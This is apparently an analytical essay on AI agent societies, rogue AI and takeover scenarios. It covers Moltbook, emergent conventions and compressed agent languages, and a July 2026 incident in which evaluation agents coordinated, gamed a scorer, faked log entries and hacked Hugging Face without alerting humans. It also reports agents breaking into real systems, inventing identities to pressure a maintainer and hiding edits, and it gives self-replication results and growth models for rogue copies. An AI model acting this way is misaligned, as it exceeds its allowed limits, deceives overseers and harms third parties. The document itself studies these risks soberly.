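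Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the effect to asking an AI to copy a picture, then copy the copy, until a slight bias in each step produces a caricature. Likewise, if each reply were 5% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about four times as effusive as the first.

People provided both speakers and set up the conversations, but did not choose the subject. These conversations reach only the first level. The copies had the same training and leanings, so they had no differences to settle and no need for a convention, and they also had no shared task.

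### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. Within days they appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a private language. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) later counted 184,909 active agents, 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

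The number of registered agents was far higher, at 1.5 million, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. The forum had also left its database open, so people could post under any agent's name.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. An agent that follows its schedule posts at regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it does not. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

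CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average time between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. Gaps of four, four, five and three hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, ten hours and 90 minutes give one well above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

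Li also traced six phenomena that had made headlines, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that showed signs of human involvement, and the forum's design had encouraged a fifth. The sixth showed mixed patterns.

Li could check the method because Moltbook happened to shut down for 44 hours, and every owner then had to log their agents in again. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, far more than their usual share. This suggests that these agents had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts.

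*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reaches almost the opposite result, estimating that people steered only 15 to 20% of active posters. This estimate is probably too low because it relies partly on what agents' profiles disclose, and owners faking a machine uprising have little reason to disclose their involvement. Li's estimate could be too high, because technical faults, like human steering, make posting irregular.

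An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still have little independence. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), its owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Timing can show that nobody prompted a particular post, but an agent may post a sermon about crustaceans because its owner told it to be devout.

The agents also had few real conversations. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 59.6% of posts received no comment. When posts did get comments, the median wait was 55 seconds. A language model can answer a post in that time, but an agent that wakes every four hours would rarely see a post that soon, so many of these comments probably came from programs that watched for new posts. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, and that 93.8% of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment. Moltbook's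 agents exchanged a huge number of messages, but the evidence that they did more than that is weak.

### Conventions that nobody dictated

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of conventions, because researchers know exactly what they told the models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery and colleagues had groups of language models play a naming game. In each round, two agents each pick a name from a list and earn points if they pick the same one. Each agent sees the results of its own past rounds but not those of other agents. The groups settled on a shared name even though nobody told the agents which one to prefer.

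In 40 runs with each pair of names, the groups chose M over Q, X over Y and Alice over Bob every time. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A from the start and then agreed on it. Ashery and colleagues also report that a group can develop a strong bias even when its members show none individually.

The groups chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs. A fair coin gives at least 24 heads in 40 tosses about 13% of the time, so the models may have no bias toward F. That makes F and J the clearest example of a convention, because if some groups settle on F and others on J, each group must have reached its own agreement. If every group chose M, the models might just share a habit.

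The game is an example of the second level in its simplest form. People designed it, listed the names and decided to reward agreement, and the agents only chose among the names.

### Languages that people cannot read

Conventions would matter more for human control if they hid what agents were telling each other. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a reason to abandon ordinary English by making every character they sent use up time. One agent can see and treat a sick alien but has to learn the treatment from a second agent, which can look it up but cannot see the patient. The treatments change from round to round, so the agents cannot memorise them and have to communicate.

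The researchers tested three models in 120 runs of 15 rounds each, with a limit of either 150 or 2,000 characters per round. In half of the runs, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds without using up characters. The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters. When they had only 150 and could discuss their performance, they developed a shorthand with its own grammar, which they could use to form and understand new combinations.

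Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured the change by perplexity, or how badly a model of English predicts a text. A perplexity of 320 means that each next piece of text is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 320 equally likely options. Average perplexity rose from 320 in the easiest condition to about 1,700 in the hardest.

They call the resulting languages incomprehensible to humans, but high perplexity does not establish that. Chess notation also looks unlike English, and people can learn to read it. The agents had to agree on their terms in the discussions between rounds, so anyone who read those discussions could learn what most of the terms meant. New agents learned the language without reading the discussions, by watching others use it. Weaker models that had failed to invent such a language could also learn one, which suggests that a company could train a cheap model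 to monitor its use.

Deliberate secrecy is harder to deal with. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers explicitly prompted models that work with both text and images to develop covert ways to describe things to each other, and other models often understood these better than people did. In *GlossoGen*, the pressure was only to be brief, and the secrecy was a side effect. Companies that charge or limit agents by message length could unintentionally create the same pressure.

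### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of agents organising themselves began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

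METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed that all the agents installed software from the same internal store and could leave messages for each other there. Late on 8 July, an agent later known as PHASEONE10841 used the store to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and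 files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to defeat one.

The agents divided the work. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to an agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents claimed ownership of shared files and could put other agents' plans on hold or veto them. When the list of messages grew too long, two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes, and the idea spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some started to sign their messages cryptographically. A later group of agents found the board and adopted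 the signatures, so the practice outlasted many of the agents that started it.

The system often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent. Agents rarely traded explicitly, though planned agent markets would depend on such trade. Most gave information away, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own task so that others could learn how the scoring worked. When agents had little budget left, those assigned as recruiters pressured them to volunteer.

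The attack grew out of this research. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own code there. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part in total, and they gained access to private code and database records. Early on 12 July many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

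*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and found out that Hugging Face already had.

Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents began using unauthorised message boards in training. In late June some gained administrator access to the shared store, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI wiped the store, worked on the weakness and restarted its tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

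### What the agents were after

METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, whereas the usual explanation in July was that they wanted the answers to the test (Fortune, 2026). Of the 100 agents METR examined from those that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or records for around 30%. METR had AI agents sort the motives and did not have time to check the results closely, so the order is more reliable than the exact numbers.

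Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. They did not see it as their job, saw no way to do it, or turned to the message board instead.

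About 7% of the agents' records contained faked entries, which were all small tests as far as METR could tell. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but the same technique could also fool a human who relies on those records.

METR's account has its own limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions with METR and could remove confidential details. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had joined the attack. METR caught the model making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view. It did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have.

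### Whether any shared aim was the agents' own

People contributed a great deal to the incident by setting impossible tasks, running thousands of agents side by side and connecting them to a store that did not isolate them from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack, but METR did not check that claim. But people had not asked for the message board, the division of labour or the attack, and they had instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness.

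One of the investigators wrote an essay about the incident for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and the Effective Altruism Forum reposted it. A commenter there suggested that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found communication useful. This simple explanation accounts for most of what happened. On this view, the agents shared a plan that no human had set in order to pursue a goal that humans had given each of them.

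The agents that risked their own tasks fit this explanation less well, because the benefits went to others. Some had little to lose, since they believed seeing the calculated flag had already disqualified them. But at least one had a very large budget left and hesitated before agreeing. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been helping other agents out of a trained habit when nobody wanted them to. METR was not asked to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this remains an open question.

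The first two levels of AI society have clearly been observed. Whether the third has been observed depends on what counts as an aim. The agents on the message board pursued a shared plan against their instructions for several days, which meets a weak definition. A strong one would require a group of agents to pursue something that none of their tasks called for, or to continue together after those tasks ended. Neither METR's report nor the other studies describe such a group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also depended on OpenAI's computers to run, and the attack lost most of its force when many of those runs ended.

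## Takeover of the internet

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, AIs that had taken over the internet would have no owner, and no single company could switch them off.

People who discuss rogue AI often conflate intrusion, survival and entrenchment. In intrusion, an AI acts on systems that nobody gave it. In survival, it keeps copies of itself running without an owner. In entrenchment, those copies become too numerous or too useful to remove. Only entrenchment amounts to a takeover of the internet, and intrusion is poor evidence for it, because an AI that can break into a system may not be able to keep running there for years.

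*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Sourbut writes that AIs have already broken into systems and out of containment, and that full escape is still hypothetical but perhaps not far off.

### Intrusions in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack became public in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each test, Claude had to find a secret hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left the connection open.

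The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic thinks this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but three incidents are too few to establish it.

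The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident the same month, but it had given its agents open internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

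In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them for approval. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases only an alert human prevented it. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Other agents went outside the rules even though they had everything they needed.

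None of this shows survival, let alone entrenchment, which would mean that people had repeatedly tried to switch the AIs off in many places and failed. Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself anywhere or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test machines. All the agents ran on computers that a known organisation controlled. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm, and the agents did not come back.

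One detail in AISI's case comes a little closer. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Only these notes and logins outlasted the run, and AISI and the platform then removed them.

### What a copy needs to survive

Researchers have studied survival for some years. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, 2024) treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. AI companies had rules about survival but have since relaxed them, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's safety policy at first included autonomous replication among the thresholds for stricter safeguards. The company demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it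 from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

An AI without an owner first needs a copy of its weights. The strongest models cannot simply copy theirs, because an agent normally has no more access to the developer's protected files than a customer does. But anyone can download the weights of open models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, so protecting the weights of the best models delays the problem by less than a year, unless the gap widens.

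AI models can be copied over the internet despite the large file sizes that sceptics point out. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, and copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes 72 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters would take almost two days. This is slow compared with a computer virus, but copying between data centres would be quicker because their connections are much faster.

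Compute is a more serious constraint. Anthropic published a study in October 2026 on whether models could manage without data centres. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an article in an investment newsletter, reports that the researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word, so this is roughly 25,000 words a day. A model writing 75 words a second would produce that in under six minutes, and an agent can use that much text on one hard task.

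Better compute costs money, and earning or spending money usually requires an identity. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models of 2026, ran into this problem during its attack on the software registry. It needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to get the money for a number, and all of them failed. It eventually found a free email provider that did not ask for one. This is a single case, but the model failed to get the money even though it could hack a security company.

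An AI that steals its compute doesn't need income, but it has to keep the machines' owners from noticing it. Whether it steals compute or pays for it, it needs upkeep, because passwords change, software updates break things, and owners replace old devices. In *SOCK*, a test that scores persistence as well as copying, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble retaining the information they needed over a long process. Anthropic's researchers tried a possible remedy, giving each new instance of a small model notes on what earlier instances had attempted.

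Finally, the AI has to survive shutdowns by keeping copies in several places and replacing those it loses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this ability, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down running copies to reclaim their resources.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench (2025) breaks self-replication into 20 tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying compute from a cloud provider. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and compute than at copying a model onto a machine and keeping it there. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require completing several in a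 row without anyone noticing.

An AI's success on separate tasks can overstate its chance of completing a whole attempt. If an attempt has four stages and the AI gets through each one 60% of the time, it completes all four only 13% of the time. Some published scores are also based on several tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each, according to Air and colleagues. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten about half the time.

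Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the complete process, in which an agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its software there, and start a copy that could answer requests. The servers were easy targets, each with one known type of weakness and no defences. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not reach theirs, so they copied those of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B.

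| | Working copy, among runs without a refusal | Working copy, among all runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| **GPT-5** (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.4** (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| **Qwen3.5-122B** (open weights) | 19% | 7% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

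Air and colleagues report the figures in the first column, and those in the second are calculated from their counts. Refusals make a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B declined the task in 77 of 124 runs, but anyone with an open model's weights can try to train away its refusals.

The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. This is the best evidence so far that survival is technically possible. However, the researchers had supplied four machines with expensive chips, told each copy where to find the next target, and paid the bills, and nobody was trying to remove the copies.

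A model that can copy itself may not try to do so unprompted. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues tested 32 models and that 11 replicated after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed," which comes close to asking a model to replicate. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously when it wrote its report, which covers models released up to October 2025.

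Anthropic's October study tested whether AI models could spread across eight virtual Android devices that the researchers had made easy to break into. Banyan Hill reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model than itself, as Opus 4.6 did when it installed Qwen. If the installed models are weaker than the original, they may be unable to spread further.

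According to Geo.tv's *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps in Anthropic's tests, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. The company estimated that they could complete it reliably by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it was reasonable to consider the scenario after the summer's incidents, but would not treat it as a prediction.

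They may partly be talking about different claims. In September Amodei had warned that within a year an AI could hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked devices. That warning is about entrenchment, whereas his company's experiments test parts of survival.

### When the number of copies grows

A simple model shows what separates survival from entrenchment. Suppose that each copy earns e dollars a day and pays c for its compute, that a new copy costs k to set up, and that people shut down a share d of all copies every day. If the copies spend all their profits on new copies, the population changes each day by the fraction

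(e − c) / k − d

and grows only if (e − c) / k is greater than d.

If e is $230, c is $200 and k is $1,000, the population grows by 3% a day without shutdowns and doubles in a little over three weeks. If people shut down 5% of the copies a day, the population shrinks by 2% a day. A thousand copies would fall to about 545 in a month, and the last would disappear after almost a year.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how sensitive the result is to small changes.

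| | Growth a day before shutdowns | With 1% shut down daily | With 5% shut down daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 3% | 2% | −2% |
| **Income falls by 10%** | 0.7% | −0.3% | −4.3% |
| **Compute gets 10% cheaper** | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| **A new copy costs half as much** | 6% | 5% | 1% |

A small rise in costs can shut down a rogue copy with a thin profit margin. Competition would probably keep margins thin, because rogue copies would sell the same work as legal AI services, which don't have to hide.

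The condition for growth can also be stated in terms of how long a copy lasts. If people shut down 5% of copies a day, a copy lasts 20 days on average and makes a profit of $600, which is less than the $1,000 needed to replace it. For the number of copies to grow, they have to last more than 33 days on average.

Growth therefore depends heavily on how long intruders go unnoticed, and the incidents of 2026 give some idea of that. The registry removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. AISI's agents misbehaved for about three days before the alarm. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the two victims the company had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. If copies lasted three days on average, people would remove a third of them every day, and almost no business could grow at that rate of loss. If they lasted three months, people would remove about 1% a day, and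 the population in the example would grow. However, a running model uses far more electricity and bandwidth than a brief intrusion, so its host has a better chance of noticing it.

If AIs steal compute, money no longer limits how many copies they can run. The population then grows if r, the number of new copies that each copy makes in a day, is greater than d, the share of copies that people shut down in a day. In Palisade's tests, later copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only about 6% of attempts at the third server in a chain. Even so, if people shut down 5% of copies a day, each copy would need less than one attempt a day to maintain the population. If real targets were a hundred times harder, each copy would need about 83 attempts a day, and that many attempts would attract attention.

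The supply of suitable machines sets another limit. If M machines are open to attack, and attempts on machines that already hold a copy achieve nothing, the population stops growing at

N = M × (1 − d / r)

copies. With 100,000 such machines, r at 10% and d at 5%, it settles at 50,000. Raising d to 8% cuts it to 20,000. Only when d exceeds 10% does it fall to zero. Defenders could also repair the machines, which reduces M. A population can therefore persist for years without taking over anything, if most of the machines that matter are not open to attack.

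Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes the study's estimate that such a replicator might have "a doubling time of days". If it doubled every four days, the number of copies would grow by about 19% a day, and defenders would have to remove nearly a fifth of them every day to stop the increase.

All these formulas assume that people remove a steady share of the AIs, an assumption that probably favours the AIs. Copies of one model behave alike, so a security company that learns to recognise one can find thousands in a single day. If it removed 90% of a population that grew by 3% a day, the rest would need 78 days to recover, or 13 days if the population doubled every four days.

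### Too many or too useful to remove

Entrenchment has a partial precedent that involved no AI. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but an unprotected device often caught it again within minutes, an example of a high r. Variants of Mirai persisted, but the internet survived. Sourbut estimates that all cybercrime does trillions of dollars of damage a year, but still calls it largely manageable.

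AI could make this kind of infection harder to manage. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worries about a worm that can improvise and find a way into devices its makers never considered. But a capable model needs many such devices working together, whereas Mirai was small enough to run on a camera. If people unplug a few of the devices, the model may stop until it finds replacements.

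Copies could also last because people want them to. A small firm might find that its cheap bookkeeping service has no owner, and keep paying because the accounts are correct. A hosting company earns rent from such copies, and a user may have grown fond of one, as in Wolfram's example of the bot with friends. In the model, usefulness both raises e and lowers d. A few thousand copies with loyal customers could be harder to remove than a million that everybody hates, since no emergency would justify the cost of removing them.

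Nobody has documented either kind of entrenchment by AI. Evidence of it would be a population of copies that did not shrink for months while well-equipped defenders tried to remove it, or one that people refused to remove after learning what it was.

### Measures of last resort

Governments might try drastic measures if ordinary security failed. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly and on its own. He assumes that the rogue AI can survive without human maintainers and threatens people on a large scale, though an entrenched AI need not be this dangerous.

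Shutting down the internet would stop copies of an AI from spreading and coordinating. The internet has no single switch, because its designers built it to survive failures. Many companies control how traffic is routed, and most of them are probably outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more concentrated, and American organisations run most of its central servers. But other computers store its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the largest exchange points and undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would still travel over satellites and private lines.

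Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm, because banks, power stations, emergency services and armed forces depend on it. People would also need other ways to coordinate the hunt for the remaining copies. A shutdown contains an AI but does not delete it. In the growth model, it reduces the number of new copies but does not change d. Copies that rent their compute would lose their income and soon run out of money, while copies on stolen machines could keep running.

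A nuclear explosion high above the ground releases an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. The pulse from a single explosion exceeds 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse would be more likely to wreck the power grid, on which people depend more than a well-prepared AI would. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer notes that if the targets were known data centres, the authorities could cut their electricity instead.

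His third measure is to send other AIs after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AIs would find its copies and delete them. Both would have to break into computers all over the world, so people would be releasing one self-replicating program to fight another. A kill switch built into these AIs would help people shut them down afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it. Strict limits might keep a hunter from becoming a threat itself, but they might also make it lose to a rogue AI that has none.

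Vermeer considers defensive AI the most promising of the three, though highly speculative. The defensive AIs would have a large advantage because their owners could run them in data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for machines. On hardware like Anthropic's TV boxes, the rogue AI might need a day to produce 25,000 words, which its opponents could produce in minutes.

Before using any of these measures, a government would have to know what it was fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to find out who or what was responsible. An attack by agents without an owner could look like one by a foreign state, and disconnecting the wrong country might start a war.

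Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably not be reliable against an AI that had spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on plans they agree on in advance. His conclusion applies to the extreme case he chose. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because they cannot reach the whole world at once. But people could use such measures thousands of times over several months against copies that still depend on human electricians.

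### Whether a Blackwall could work

Vermeer sets aside local measures such as separating networks, as the Blackwall does in *Cyberpunk*, although he expects them to be an important part of any overall strategy. Armies and banks already keep some systems separate from the internet, and OpenAI created a similar small partition, with the AI inside it, when it switched to training on stored web pages.

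No such wall would be perfect. Sourbut points out that even systems with no internet connection can sometimes be breached, with ingenuity or an insider's help. If a protected network had 1,000 connections to the outside, each with a 0.1% chance of letting a copy through in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%.

But an imperfect wall can still be useful. Suppose the machines inside are all in good repair, so that a copy that gets in makes 0.02 new copies a day, and defenders remove 20% of copies a day. Each leak would then lead to about 0.11 further copies on average before the line died out. Most of the protection comes from the condition of the machines inside, and the wall only has to make leaks rare enough for the defenders to keep up.

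The abandoned side would also differ from the Old Net in the games, because people would supply its electricity and could switch it off one region at a time. They would hesitate only if they still used it, in which case they would not really have left. A real partition would therefore probably consist of many clean networks within an internet that people no longer trust, with constant traffic between them. Businesses inside the clean networks would face the same temptation as the gangs in the games, since the AIs outside might offer cheap work to anyone willing to open a connection.

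Somebody would also have to decide which machines to admit. Hospitals and banks could afford new equipment and regular inspections. People with old phones and cheap cameras would be the last to get in, because nobody repairs those devices.

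## War with machines

AIs that had spread through the internet could steal files and cripple banks, but to guard a power station or rebuild a bombed one, they would need machines that can move, lift and shoot, and a way to keep those machines working.

In a physical war with machines, AIs use force against humans for their own ends, and humans can fight back for a while. A conflict counts as this kind of war only if the AIs chose to fight. In a war between two states, governments make that choice, even if software picks every target. If a sentry gun mistakes a farmer for a soldier, the death is an accident because the gun has no goals of its own. This is true however many such guns an army owns.

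Accidents with AI weapons could still start a war, though it would be between humans. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take up an argument from a 2023 discussion of AI in nuclear command. States usually settle a misunderstanding by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. If an AI weapon sinks a foreign ship and the weapon's owners can't explain why or promise that it won't happen again, the other side has little reason to believe it was a mistake.

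A military AI that ignores an order to stand down is harder to classify. If it fires because it calculates that a strike will win its country's war, it is still pursuing a goal people gave it, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. But it would be at war with humans if it used its weapons against its own government to stay in command.

### Robots and the factories that make them

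The omniums in *Overwatch* are factories that build robots without human workers. Real robot factories are much more limited. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, describes RoboFab, where Agility makes between 150 and 500 humanoid robots a year. Agility hopes to reach 10,000 a year with a staff of 500. Even then, the factory would need one worker for every 20 robots it built in a year, not counting the people who make the parts.

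Factories worldwide were using five million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Few of them would be useful as soldiers. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of the new ones move goods or tend other machines, and 16% weld or solder. Chinese factories have about two million, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), and 59% of the robots installed in 2025 went to China. An AI side that wanted a large industrial base would therefore have to control territory in a few countries.

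Humanoid robots could in principle go wherever soldiers and mechanics go, but very few exist. In its first count, the federation found about 7,000 sales in 2025, many to research institutions or companies collecting training data, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16,000. The federation's count leaves out consumer and military models, which may explain part of the gap. Carmakers are testing humanoids, usually one or two at a time but sometimes by the dozen.

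The table adds Denain and Rivière's estimates for other machines. The last column is a judgement about present models.

| | Made or installed in 2025 | Use to an AI side in a war |
|---|---|---|
| **Wheeled robots** | About 33 million, mostly vacuum cleaners | Almost none |
| **Drones** | About 16 million | Scouting and attack, if somebody arms and recharges them |
| **Industrial robots** | Over 600,000 | Making weapons and parts, mostly from a fixed position |
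| **Four-legged robots** | About 81,000 | Patrols and inspection |
| **Humanoids** | 7,000 to 16,000 | Little so far |

Weapons are the easiest item to obtain. Small workshops began making attack drones for the war in Ukraine, and production rose to more than two million a year. Machines that can do a mechanic's job are much harder to make. A humanoid needs precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A typical model uses six of one type and four of another, and the world makes about three million of the first and two million of the second each year. Either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all the reducers go to humanoids.

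That limit can rise. Denain and Rivière think if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly five to ten million. Manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries.

The number of robots that an army can keep running also depends on how long each one lasts. It settles at

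N = P / (w + x)

where P is the number built each year, w is the yearly rate at which robots wear out, and x is the yearly rate at which the enemy destroys them. Suppose that AIs control factories that build three million humanoids a year. If a robot lasts three years, w is one third, and the total settles at nine million. If people destroy robots at a rate of one half a year, it falls to 3.6 million. But if a robot lasts only a month, w is 12, and the AIs never have more than 250,000, even in peacetime. The same robots would also have to run the mines and power stations, so heavy losses at the front could reduce P as well.

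### Self-sufficiency

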